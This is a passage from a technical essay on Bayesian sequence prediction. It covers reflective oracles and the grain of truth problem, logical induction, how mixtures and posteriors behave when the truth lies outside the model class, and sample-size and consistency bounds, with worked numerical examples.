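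Small classes with this property are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. A Bayesian who expects such an opponent does best with a strategy from the same class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

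Leike and colleagues solved the problem for a very large class by using an oracle, an imaginary device from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about any program T, including itself, to find out whether T outputs 1 on a given input with a probability above some threshold. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

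That exception prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules then allow random answers. Every reflective oracle has to answer this query yes half the time. If the threshold were 0.3 instead of one half, it would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

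With this oracle, a program can estimate another program's output probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten queries narrow a probability to an interval about a thousandth wide. If a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle's answers determine how to divide the missing probability among the possible outputs, so every program defines a proper distribution.

Programs with this oracle can generate every computable world. Leike and colleagues proved that they can also generate a universal mixture over all the worlds such programs can generate, which a deterministic oracle can't achieve.

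The mixture's diagonal world is now in the class too, but it does little harm. This world outputs whichever symbol the mixture considers less likely, and when the forecast is exactly one half, the oracle's answer determines the symbol. Suppose this world's prior weight is 2^−100. By dominance, the mixture's expected extra loss on it is at most 100 bits. Each symbol for which the forecast isn't exactly one half adds at least 1 bit to this loss, so there are at most 100 such symbols on average. For the rest, the forecast is one half, and almost all of the outcomes are close to fair coin flips.

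The agent can also use the oracle to choose actions. To compare two actions, it writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability of one half plus half the difference between their values, and queries the oracle on whether this probability is above one half. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but then it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. The class therefore contains the strategies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class, so equally powerful agents can each give positive weight to the other's actual strategy.

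Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They complete the solution by constructing a suitable class of strategies and proving that Bayesian players with the right priors approach a Nash equilibrium.

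If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. The first wins when the coins match and endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But neither experiments, because each has a dogmatic prior like that of the agent that never left its room, even though both priors give positive weight to the truth.

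Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Such agents come to play approximate best responses to each other, even in an unknown game. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* calls this clear evidence that the problem isn't inherently unsolvable, but also points out that Thompson sampling loses a lot of reward before it converges. Acting on a randomly picked hypothesis could be disastrous in a world where one mistake is fatal.

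### What the oracle costs

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. The first proof that one exists gave no method for finding it, but Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges to one. At stage k, the search assigns answers to the first k queries, to precision 2^−k, and checks them by running the relevant programs for k steps. If it finds no consistent way to extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each answer converges, but nobody can tell when it is close to its final value.

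Reflective oracles are therefore limit computable, like the forecasts of the ordinary universal mixture. The new mixture is no harder to compute in this sense, even though it covers worlds that contain predictors as powerful as itself. But limit computability gives no useful bound on running time. If a designer stops the search by any computable rule, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it again.

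All the players also need the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that their result makes Nash equilibria natural only to the extent that sharing a reflective oracle is natural. Many reflective oracles exist, since the rules leave some answers open. If two designers approximate different oracles, neither is guaranteed that their class contains the other's agent. Rival companies, for example, would have to agree on an arbitrary choice of oracle before the theorem covered their agents.

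### Rules about part of a sequence

Kusum has used reflective oracles to answer part of the infra-Bayesian criticism. Suppose that every even-numbered bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary universal mixture, M, can fail to learn even this rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that the rescaled version of M does learn such rules. They also constructed a sequence in which M's own forecasts determine the odd bits. The copying rule always holds in that sequence, but however much of it M has processed, M still gives some later even bits a probability well below 1.

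The reflective mixture learns the rule for the even bits because its class contains a hypothesis that predicts the even bits by that rule and uses the mixture's own forecasts for the odd bits. The class contains this hypothesis because programs with the oracle can compute those forecasts. The hypothesis and the mixture have the same loss on the odd bits, so the mixture can do worse only on the even bits. Dominance bounds the mixture's total extra loss, so its probability for the correct even bit must approach 1.

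Kusum's general theorem covers any rule that gives computable lower and upper limits for the probability of the next bit. In any world that obeys the rule, computable or not, the mixture's forecasts approach the range between those limits. The expected sum of their squared distances from that range is at most about 0.35 · (K + C), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the limits and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. Solomonoff's bound on total error has the same form, but its K is the length of the shortest program for the whole world.

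So a mixture can learn a partial law about a world it doesn't contain, which is one of the main things infra-Bayesians want from a learner. But the theorem is only about forecasts. An agent that has to bet on the odd bits still needs probabilities for them, as Bob did for Omega's choice. The theorem's predictor is also incomputable, so Kusum's result doesn't show that any mixture people could run would learn these rules.

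### Logical induction

In their 2016 work on logical induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the goal of covering every computable world. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as the statement that the trillionth digit of π is 7, before anyone has proved or disproved them. It revises these probabilities every day, and they serve as prices in an imaginary market. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

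A logical inductor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it too. The diagonal case is a statement that its own price today is below one half. A trader who buys it whenever the price is below one half, and sells it otherwise, would always profit. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this strategy by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. The inductor can then keep the prices of such statements close to one half without any permitted trader being able to exploit it, much as a reflective oracle answers the paradoxical query at random.

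A logical inductor's guarantees are weaker than a reflective mixture's. Kusum compares their guarantees on errors in one direction, such as prices that are too high on average. For the reflective mixture, a suitably weighted average of the errors converges to zero on every sequence, as long as the total weight grows without limit. For a logical inductor, the corresponding average is guaranteed only to keep returning close to zero, unless the inductor also gets feedback about the outcomes in time.

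Logical inductors are computable, but the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues describe is far too slow to use. It simulates a growing list of traders and searches for suitable prices by brute force. Its guarantees hold in the limit, with no practical bound on how long a user would have to wait. Like the time-bounded mixture, it needs much more computation than the strategies it competes with.

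## How mixtures behave when the truth lies outside the class

Any mixture that a computer can run leaves out some computable worlds, and the irreflexivity argument implies that the world it runs in is one of them. Dominance still limits how far the mixture's log loss can exceed that of any hypothesis with positive weight. But this bound doesn't determine whether the posterior settles on a hypothesis, or which one. Both depend on the shape of the class as well as its size.

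### The nearest hypothesis

The simplest case is independent data. Take again the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with a class that contains only the fair coin and the 80% coin, now with equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by 1.6, which is 0.68 bits of evidence for it. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4, which is 1.32 bits against it. The average gain per flip is

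0.7 × 0.678 − 0.3 × 1.322 ≈ 0.078 bits.

After 1,000 flips the total is about 78 bits, give or take 29, so the fair coin has almost no weight left.

The same calculation works for any two hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂. The expected evidence per observation in favor of ν₁ is

E[log (ν₁/ν₂)] = D(μ‖ν₂) − D(μ‖ν₁),

because the truth's own log probability cancels out. In the example, this is 0.119 − 0.041. By the law of large numbers, the average evidence approaches its expected value, so in a finite class the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

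The posterior doesn't show that this hypothesis is false, because it only reflects how well the hypotheses predict the data relative to each other. After 10,000 flips, the 80% coin has practically all the weight, although counting the heads would show that it is wrong. Since KL divergence is an average, the nearest hypothesis can still give a rare danger far too low a probability, as the model of the warehouse robot did.

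### Two equally distant hypotheses

Now suppose that the coin is fair, and that the class contains only an 80% coin and a 20% coin, with equal prior weights. Both have the same KL divergence from the truth, about 0.32 bits per flip. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so after H heads and T tails the odds are

4^(H − T).

The difference H − T is a random walk that moves up or down by one at each flip. With probability 1 it returns to zero infinitely often, but it spends a shrinking share of its time near zero. After 10,000 flips its average size is about 80, and a difference of that size gives odds of 4^80 to 1. The chance that the difference is at most 2 in either direction is about 2.4%.

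The posterior therefore almost always puts nearly all its weight on one false hypothesis, and it switches between the two forever. The forecasts are close to 80% or 20% most of the time, and their average extra loss stays near 0.32 bits per flip. Before any data, the mixture's forecast was 50%, which is exactly right, so updating made the forecasts worse. Dominance still holds, since the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better hypothesis.

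An exact tie would be a coincidence, but a near tie has similar effects for a long time. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the drift towards the 80% hypothesis takes about 250,000 flips to match the typical size of the random swings. When the data aren't independent, the swings can occur without a tie, as they did with Laplace's rule on the doubling runs.

A richer class can stop the swings if it contains the missing hypothesis. The fair coin, added with a prior weight of one in a million, typically overtakes the other two hypotheses after about 85 flips.

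### Regression with the wrong noise

In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen published experiments in which Bayesian linear regression went wrong in a related way. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of other variables plus random noise. Their models assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but the data they generated broke this assumption. Each data point had a 50% chance of being an exact zero for all the variables and the number to be predicted. Otherwise, the number was a weighted sum of the variables plus normally distributed noise.

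The learner's models included the correct weighted sum. In one version, the sum used only 4 of the 50 variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and the model with those coefficients was the nearest to the truth in KL divergence. But as the sample grew, the posterior moved towards larger and larger models that fitted the noise, and its predictions of the number got worse. With a fixed number of variables, the posterior eventually recovers, but only after far more data than it should need.

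The larger models did well because their average could imitate the missing noise pattern. Models with different coefficients make the same prediction when all the variables are zero and different predictions elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at the easy points and wide at the others. No single model in the class has this shape, and it gives the average a lower log loss than the best single model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The log-loss guarantee still holds, but it doesn't ensure that the regression estimates the weighted sum well, which is what people usually want from it.

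Their repair is a tempered posterior, which raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior weight of ν ∝ w(ν) · ν(x)^η.

A smaller η makes the posterior respond more slowly to evidence. SafeBayes chooses the η that would have given the lowest average log loss if a single model, drawn at random from the posterior, had predicted each new point. This criterion penalizes a posterior spread over individually bad models, even if their average predicts well. On the misspecified data, SafeBayes chose small values of η and predicted much better than the ordinary posterior.

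Tempering has a price when the class is right. With η = 0.5, every observation counts for half as much, so the posterior needs about twice as much data to reach the same odds. The bound on the mixture's regret relative to a hypothesis of weight w also rises, from log₂ (1/w) to (1/η) log₂ (1/w). (This follows because an average of probabilities, raised to the power η, is at least the average of the probabilities raised to that power.)

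Tempering does not fix every problem either. In the tied example, η = 0.5 changes the odds from 4^(H − T) to 2^(H − T), so they swing less widely but never settle. In a finite class with a single nearest hypothesis and independent data, the standard and tempered posteriors both concentrate on that hypothesis, so tempering matters only before they do. Adding models whose noise depends on the variables would address the cause, but the designer has to think of them or use a class rich enough to include them already.

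### The cost of misspecification under log loss

The regression shows what can happen to the posterior, but the extra log loss is often very small, at least relative to the best hypothesis in the class. Vituri and Feder measure this extra loss by minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve when it competes with the best hypothesis in Θ and the truth can be anywhere in the larger class Φ.

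They build on a 2021 result by Feder and Yury Polyanskiy for independent data. Under mild conditions, the minimax regret is at least what it would be if the truth were known to lie in Θ, and at most what it would be if the truth lay in a slightly enlarged Θ, plus a term that shrinks to zero. When the truth is far from Θ, every hypothesis in Θ predicts poorly, so the learner is compared with a weak benchmark. The formula for the regret adds the information that the data carry about the truth and subtracts the truth's distance from Θ.

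In one numerical example, Θ contains the coins with biases between 25% and 75%, and the learner forecasts one flip after seeing about a thousand. Allowing any true bias from 0% to 100% raises the minimax regret by only about 0.2%.

The best learner in that setting may average over all of Φ, so its designer needs to know what Φ is. Vituri and Feder also study learners that can average only over Θ, as someone using a misspecified mixture does. For the same coins, this restriction raises the total regret by about 0.3 bits, however long the sequence is. Their formulas give a minimax regret after 1,000 flips of about 3.0 bits if the truth is in Θ, and about 3.3 bits if it can be any coin.

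But suppose the true bias is 95%. The nearest coin in Θ has a bias of 75%, and it loses 0.21 bits per flip more than the truth does, or about 208 bits over the 1,000 flips. The learner's regret, which is at most about 3.3 bits, doesn't include this loss. Extending Θ to include higher biases can reduce the loss, but changing how the learner averages over the existing coins can't.

The extra regret is also small for some dependent data. If Θ contains all fixed-bias coins and the true coin nearly always alternates, the extra regret approaches about 0.72 bits. The mixture can even beat the nearest hypothesis by a wide margin. If the true coin nearly always repeats its last result, the nearest fixed bias is 50%, but a sequence may be all heads or all tails. On 1,000 heads in a row, the 50% hypothesis loses 1,000 bits, while Laplace's rule loses about 10.

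These small constants apply to smooth families with a fixed number of parameters. Vituri and Feder also describe a case where the general bounds are much looser. In that case, each observation is an infinite list of noisy numbers. Under Θ, only the first number can have a nonzero mean, while under Φ later numbers can too, within limits that shrink down the list. Enlarging Θ even slightly adds infinitely many parameters. The lower bound on regret grows like log n, and the upper bound like (log n)².

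### A truth inside an arbitrary class

Daniil Ryabko drops the assumptions of smoothness and independence and allows the class to be any set of processes. He calls the case realizable if the truth is in the set, even if the mixture gives it no weight. This is weaker than the usual requirement that the truth have positive prior weight. The difference matters for uncountable classes, because no prior can give every member positive weight.

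His positive theorem begins with any class C and any predictor ρ, however clever. There is then a mixture of countably many members of C whose expected loss satisfies

mixture's loss ≤ ρ's loss + 8 log₂ n + smaller terms,

for every number of observations n and every truth in C. After a million flips, the main extra term is about 160 bits, which is under 0.0002 bits per flip.

The proof works by counting. If a process μ in C nearly always generates strings of length n to which it gives about 2^10 times the probability that ρ does, then ρ gives the set of those strings a probability of only about 2^−10. At most about 2^10 such sets can exist without overlapping, so a list of roughly that many processes covers nearly all the strings that matter. Giving each process a weight of about 2^−10 adds about 10 bits of loss, which cancels the 10 bits by which the process beats ρ. Ryabko repeats this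 for every length and every size of advantage, and the logarithmic term accounts for the extra loss from dividing the weight among all these cases.

The theorem applies even to some classes of deterministic hypotheses. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) considers all sequences in which the long-run share of heads is one third, treating each as a hypothesis that rules out every other sequence. Predicting heads with probability one third on every flip loses about 0.92 bits per flip on these sequences, and no predictor has a better worst case. Yet a mixture of countably many of these hypotheses does equally well in the long run. For any sequence in the class and any length, the mixture includes a sequence that agrees with it up to that length.

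A fixed number of bits can't replace the logarithmic term in every case. Ryabko shows this with the sequences that are all tails from some point on. Forecasting a fair coin loses exactly 1 bit per flip on these sequences. A mixture of them must eventually give too little prior weight to sequences whose last head comes very late. At infinitely many lengths, the mixture loses more than the fair-coin forecast on some of them, and the excess grows without limit, though possibly very slowly.

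The positive theorem proves that a good mixture exists but gives no algorithm for finding one. The proof also starts from the predictor ρ, which a designer who needs a mixture may not have.

### A truth outside the class

Ryabko's other theorem is about regret when the truth can be anything. For some classes, there is a predictor whose average regret relative to every member vanishes, while every Bayesian combination of the members has regret that grows in proportion to n on some data.

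The construction uses three outcomes, which can stand for heads, tails and landing on the edge. Take a coin that lands heads 11% of the time and tails otherwise, and consider the sequences of heads and tails whose share of heads converges quickly enough to 11%. For each such sequence x, the class contains a hypothesis that works as follows:

- As long as every flip so far has matched x, it forecasts heads with probability 11% and tails with probability 89%.
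- After the first mismatch, it forecasts that the coin will land on its edge every time.

If one of these hypotheses generates the data, the flips depart from x after about five flips on average, and everything afterwards is easy to predict. If the data instead follow x exactly forever, the hypothesis built on x keeps forecasting 11% and 89% and loses about 0.5 bits per flip. The simple 11% coin, which is not in the class, also loses about 0.5 bits per flip. Combining this coin with a few hypotheses about landing on the edge gives a predictor whose average regret against every member is zero.

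A Bayesian restricted to the members does much worse. After 1,000 flips, the coin has about 2^500 typical strings, each with a probability of about 2^−500. The only hypotheses not ruled out are those whose sequences begin with the observed string. They give it a probability of about 2^−500, and the mixture multiplies this by their share of the prior weight. The shares for all the strings sum to 1, so a typical string's share is at most about 2^−500. The mixture's probability for the string is therefore about 2^−1000, and its loss is 1 bit per flip, no better than a fair coin's.

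Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the members also fail, including methods that weight experts by their past success. Each member already assigns too little probability to the data it predicts best, and any combination lowers that probability further, so a successful predictor has to work without the members.

### Why dominance still holds

This is consistent with dominance, which bounds the mixture's regret relative to a member of weight w by log₂(1/w). If the class is countable, every member can have positive weight, and the mixture's average regret relative to each one then goes to zero. The counterexample needs an uncountable class, where any prior gives positive weight to only countably many members and dominance gives no bound for the others.

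A mixture over an uncountable class can still predict well. Laplace's mixture over all possible coin biases does, because similar biases give similar forecasts. In the counterexample, any two hypotheses eventually disagree completely, so none has neighbours that keep giving similar forecasts.

Ryabko turns this into a sufficient condition. If countably many hypotheses can approximate the average log loss of every member of a class as closely as desired on all sequences, a mixture of them has vanishing average regret. The class of all finite-memory processes meets this condition. In these processes, the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of previous ones.

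For the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time, no predictor of any kind has vanishing average regret. To prove this, Ryabko takes any sequence t of heads and tails and builds a stationary process from a counter. At each step, the counter goes up by one with probability two thirds and returns to zero otherwise. The process outputs a special marker when the counter is at zero and the kth symbol of t when it is at k. If the data are t, this process gives each next symbol a probability of two thirds, so it loses about 0.58 bits per flip. A predictor with vanishing regret would have to do as well on every sequence of heads and tails, but every predictor loses at least 1 bit per flip on some of them.

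Yet if a stationary process generates the data, the average error of a known mixture goes to zero. Enlarging the class from finite-memory to stationary processes therefore removes the guarantee only when the truth lies outside the class.

The universal mixture avoids both difficulties because only countably many environments are computable. It also does well on the 11% counterexample's data. The simple coin has a short program, so the mixture's loss exceeds the coin's by at most a fixed number of bits. The counterexample depends on a class that leaves out the best summary of its own members, which a richer class can include.

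### Data that some member predicts well

*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) describes a case between these two. Suppose a forecaster's hypotheses are Markov chains, in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. The forecaster might believe that the weather is a Markov chain. A weaker belief is that some Markov chain predicts the weather with an error that shrinks to zero, even if the weather isn't a Markov chain itself. The weakest position is to assume nothing about the weather and try to do as well as the best Markov chain, however badly that chain does.

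The middle position is reasonable for a coin that wears down with use, so that its chance of heads drifts from 80% towards 70%. No coin of fixed bias describes it exactly, but the average extra loss from predicting with a 70% coin goes to zero. Ryabko proves that if a single predictor succeeds on all the data that at least one member of a class predicts well in this sense, then so does a mixture of countably many members. The result covers only the long run and gives no rate. It also doesn't guarantee that such a predictor exists, and for the class of stationary processes none does.

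The answers also depend on how error is measured. If a predictor has to get the probabilities of all future events right, and not just the next one on average, the three positions become equivalent. But that standard is so strict that no single predictor meets it even for every coin of fixed bias.

### What a larger class can repair

Ryabko concludes from his two theorems that it is better to choose a class large enough to include the truth, even if the best achievable error is then above zero. He imagines a statistician whose model captures some aspects of a process and leaves others unexplained. She could keep her model and try to minimize regret, but she may be unable to tell whether that is possible for her class. He advises her to enlarge the model by allowing the unexplained part to be any sequence. For example, a market might be predictable only after a price drop and arbitrary the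 rest of the time.

In the earlier example, every even-numbered flip copies the one before it. The enlarged class contains every sequence that obeys this rule. A Bayesian can treat the odd flips as tosses of a fair coin and lose 0.5 bits per flip on average, and no predictor has a lower worst-case loss. This mixture is easy to compute even if the odd flips come from a process far too complex to simulate. The truth is then in the class in Ryabko's sense, although no hypothesis describes it exactly, so his advice doesn't conflict with the irreflexivity argument.

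It does share the limits of infra-Bayesianism's partial laws, since a class in which everything is arbitrary supports nothing better than guessing.

The other failures can be fixed by adding the missing hypothesis, if the learner has the resources to include it. Adding the fair coin stops the swings between the 80% and 20% coins, adding a model of uneven noise corrects the regression, and adding the 11% coin fixes the mixture in Ryabko's counterexample. The universal mixture already contains a version of each of these hypotheses.

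A usable mixture can be enormous and still contain nothing close to the truth. Suppose a cipher generates the flips from a secret key of 128 random bits, and the mixture contains every program of up to 40 bits. None of these programs can contain the key, so the closest hypothesis is a fair coin, which loses 1 bit per flip. Allowing programs of up to 50 bits makes the class about a thousand times larger but no closer to the truth. The ideal universal mixture would lose in total at most the combined length, in bits, of the cipher's program and the key, and would then predict every flip almost perfectly.

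## How fast a very rich mixture learns

The universal mixture learns the cipher quickly because the cipher's program and key are short. A full description of a realistic world would be far longer, and the mixture's guarantee weakens in proportion to that length. So even if the mixture's class contains the truth, the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful.

### Sample sizes from the universal bound

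Solomonoff's theorem limits the total expected squared error to K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length of the true world's program in bits. Dividing by the number of observations n gives a limit on the average:

average squared error ≤ 0.693 · K(μ)/n.

For coin flips, an average of 0.01 means that forecasts miss the true probability by about 7 percentage points. The bound guarantees this only after about 69 observations for every bit of the program that computes the true probabilities.

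| Length of the true program | Limit on total squared error | Observations until the average must be below 0.01 | Time at one observation per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 69 | 7,000 | 2 hours |
| 10^6 bits | 693,000 | 7 × 10^7 | 2.2 years |
| 10^9 bits | 6.9 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^10 | 2,200 years |

A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, about the length of a short novel.

The actual total error is unlikely to exceed these figures by much. Hutter cites a result that, for a closely related measure of error, the probability of the actual total exceeding the limit by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For the million-bit truth, the chance of exceeding 693,000 by 20 or more is less than one in 20,000.

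The timing of the errors is much less certain. Imagine a quiz with a million yes-or-no questions, where someone has chosen each answer by tossing a coin. At every step the quizmaster draws a question at random, and the learner forecasts the answer and then sees it. The learner has to guess whenever a question is new, and each guess adds 0.5 to the total squared error, which comes to about 500,000. After 10 million steps only about 45 questions are still new, and the forecasts are nearly perfect. The average squared error per step is still 0.05, because it includes the early guesses.

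Now suppose the learner instead sees a billion heads in a row, followed by the same million answers one after another. The true program is hardly any longer, and the total error is again about 500,000. But the learner now forecasts almost perfectly for a billion steps and then guesses a million times in a row. Its average error over all steps so far never rises above 0.0005 during those guesses. The bound permits both patterns, and Hutter acknowledges that after a fixed number of observations it gives "no guarantee on the next instance".

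He reports a better result for independent draws from a single distribution, as in the random quiz. The expected error at step n is then at most proportional to K(μ)/n, so it can't be large late in the sequence.

### What simple approximations buy

Defenders of the universal mixture can reply that it doesn't have to learn the whole truth before it predicts well. Its extra loss is never more than that of any model in the class plus a penalty for the model's length. Suppose that a model of 10,000 bits has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per step from a million-bit truth. Over a million steps, the mixture's extra loss is at most

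10,000 × 0.693 + 1,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 7,900 nats.

That is about 0.008 nats per step. Squared error is never larger than KL divergence, so the average squared error is below 0.01 after a million observations rather than 70 million.

There may be a series of such models, each longer and more accurate than the one before. The table gives the upper bound that each of four models of the same world places on the mixture's total extra loss, in nats. The models diverge from the truth by 0.05, 0.001, 0.00001 and 0 nats per step.

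| Observations | 1,000-bit model | 10,000-bit model | 100,000-bit model | Full truth (10^6 bits) | Lowest limit per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1,200 | 6,900 | 69,300 | 693,000 | 0.12 |
| 10^6 | 50,700 | 7,900 | 69,300 | 693,000 | 0.008 |
| 10^8 | 5 million | 107,000 | 70,300 | 693,000 | 0.0007 |
| 10^11 | 5 billion | 100 million | 1.07 million | 693,000 | 0.000007 |

The 10,000-bit model gives the lowest limit from about 127,000 to about 63 million observations, the 100,000-bit model from there to 62 billion, and the full truth after that. So for most practical purposes, having good short models in the class matters more than having the exact truth in it.

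This is the best argument for a rich mixture. It shows that the mixture's average loss will be low wherever such models exist, but the theorem can't guarantee that they do. The success of science suggests that many parts of the world have such models. The quiz has none, because a 10,000-bit program can store the answers to only about 1% of the questions, and the learner has to wait for the rest.

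The average also doesn't show which events the short model gets wrong. Like the model of the warehouse robot, it may be accurate about everything except a rare danger.

### Truths with no weight of their own

All these limits require a hypothesis with positive prior weight, either the truth or a good model of it. No prior can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class, such as all possible distributions of measurement errors. Statisticians therefore often require only that the truth be in the support of the prior, which means that every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, has positive weight. Laplace's prior over coin biases has every bias in its support, though no single bias has positive weight.

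For smooth families with a fixed number of parameters, the lack of positive weight on the true distribution adds little loss, as Laplace's rule showed for coins. Hutter gives the main term of the extra loss as (d/2) ln (n/2π) for d parameters and n observations. With a million parameters and 100 million observations, this term is 8.3 million nats, or 0.083 per observation, so the number of parameters matters much more than the lack of positive weight.

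In other classes, having the truth in the support guarantees almost nothing. An example adapted from Ryabko shows this. Suppose the sun will rise every day forever, but each hypothesis is that it will rise for exactly k days and then never again, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every hypothesis is false, but the truth is still in the support, because for any number of days, some hypotheses with positive weight agree with the truth for that long.

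How fast the mixture learns depends on how fast the prior weights shrink. If each hypothesis has half the weight of the one before it, the mixture gives the next sunrise a probability of exactly one half, however many sunrises it has seen. If the kth hypothesis instead has a weight proportional to 1/k², the probability of another sunrise is about 99.9% after a thousand days. After a million days, the total loss is about a million bits with the halving weights and about 21 bits with the 1/k² weights.

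### Posteriors that settle on something false

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, for independent data, the posterior converges to the truth unless the truth belongs to an exceptional set to which the prior gives probability zero. If the class is countable, a truth with positive weight can't belong to that set. Bengio and colleagues point out that this argument fails for an uncountable class, where any particular truth may be an exception. A Bayesian is certain in advance that the truth is not an exception, but that certainty comes from the prior, and whether to trust the prior is what's in dispute.

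David Freedman showed in 1963 that there are exceptions even among truths in the support, by constructing a prior over distributions on the whole numbers whose posterior concentrates on a false distribution. In 1965 he proved that for most combinations of prior and truth, in a topological sense of "most", the posterior doesn't converge to the truth. These results need infinitely many possible outcomes. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) proves that for a die with a fixed number of sides, any prior with enough weight everywhere gives a posterior concentrated near the observed proportions.

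Making a prior richer can even stop its posterior from converging to the truth. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, start from a tail-free prior, which builds a distribution by repeatedly splitting the whole numbers in independent random proportions. Its posterior converges to the truth, but may no longer do so once they add a single hypothesis with positive weight.

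An added hypothesis can come to dominate the sunrise mixture with halving weights. Suppose the added hypothesis is that the sun rises with probability 90% each day, independently of other days, and its prior weight is one in a million. Each sunrise multiplies its odds against all the other hypotheses combined by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so it has more than half the weight after 25 days. The posterior then concentrates on this false hypothesis. Without the added hypothesis, the posterior would keep only hypotheses that agreed with the truth on every day so far.

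Yet the forecasts improve, from 50% to 90%. In general, an added hypothesis can gain most of the posterior weight only by predicting the data better than the original mixture did. By dominance, adding a hypothesis of weight w raises the total log loss by at most log₂ (1/(1 − w)) bits, which is tiny if w is small. Enlarging the class in this way can therefore do almost no harm to the forecasts, but it may stop the posterior from identifying the truth.

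### A measurement problem with a rich prior

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives more natural examples, in which someone estimates a quantity θ from measurements with random errors. In one of them, retold in the blog post *The second coming of Cauchy*, the prior for θ is a standard bell curve around zero. The prior for the distribution of errors is a Dirichlet process, a common way to spread a prior over all possible distributions. It is centred on the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but makes large errors much more common. The errors are assumed to be symmetric around zero, which gives θ a definite meaning.

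Suppose that θ is really 0 and that each error is very close to +3 or −3, with equal probability, but no two measurements are exactly equal. The true error distribution is in the prior's support, so the learner might seem able to discover the two clusters and place θ halfway between them.

It can't, because the Dirichlet process expects exact repeats. When there are none, each new error counts as a fresh draw from the Cauchy distribution. The learner therefore scores a value of θ by multiplying the terms 1/(1 + (x − θ)²) for all measurements x, as if it had assumed Cauchy errors from the start. (Values of θ exactly halfway between two measurements need separate treatment, but they don't change the outcome.) For one measurement near +3 and one near −3, the scores are:

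| Value of θ | Term for +3 | Term for −3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 2.83 | 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| −2.83 | 0.029 | 0.97 | 0.028 |

Each such pair of measurements multiplies the odds against the truth by about 2.8, so after a few hundred measurements the truth has practically no posterior weight. Each measurement near +3 multiplies the odds of 2.83 against −2.83 by about 34, and each one near −3 divides them by 34. So although this class seems to leave nothing out, the posterior keeps jumping between two wrong answers, as it did for the fair coin in a class that contained only an 80% coin and a 20% coin.

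Diaconis and Freedman concluded that even a Dirichlet prior can mislead "if used too aggressively". They later reviewed the problem of fitting a curve without fixing its general shape in advance, and found that natural priors can fail there too, although some succeed.

### Conditions for convergence and speed

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found two conditions that together exclude these failures when the data are independent. Let W(r) be the total prior weight of all hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is at most r². The first condition is that W(r) is positive for every r above zero, which replaces ordinary closeness to the truth with closeness in KL divergence. The second is that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from all hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero. The posterior weight of that neighbourhood then goes to 1.

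Both counterexamples violate the requirement on W(r). The hypothesis that the sun stops rising after k days gives the true sequence probability zero from then on, so its divergence is infinite. A Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions, which also have infinite divergence from a smooth distribution of errors.

The argument for forecasts is short. Keeping only the hypotheses counted in W(r), and ignoring the rest of the mixture, gives

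average extra loss after n observations ≤ r² + (1/n) ln (1/W(r)).

For a fixed r, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. Since r can be as small as desired, the average extra loss goes to zero, without any requirement about tests.

Identifying the shape of the distribution takes more than Schwartz's requirement on W(r). In 1999, Andrew Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman gave conditions under which the prior also must not give too much weight to very rough distributions. A rough distribution can fit the data well by accident if its narrow spikes fall on the observed points.

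Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart turned such conditions into rates in 2000. Roughly, the posterior concentrates within a constant multiple of a shrinking distance r_n if two things hold:

- The prior weight W(r_n) is at least e^(−C·n·r_n²), for some constant C.
- About e^(n·r_n²) balls of radius r_n can cover the class, apart from a part with extremely small prior weight.

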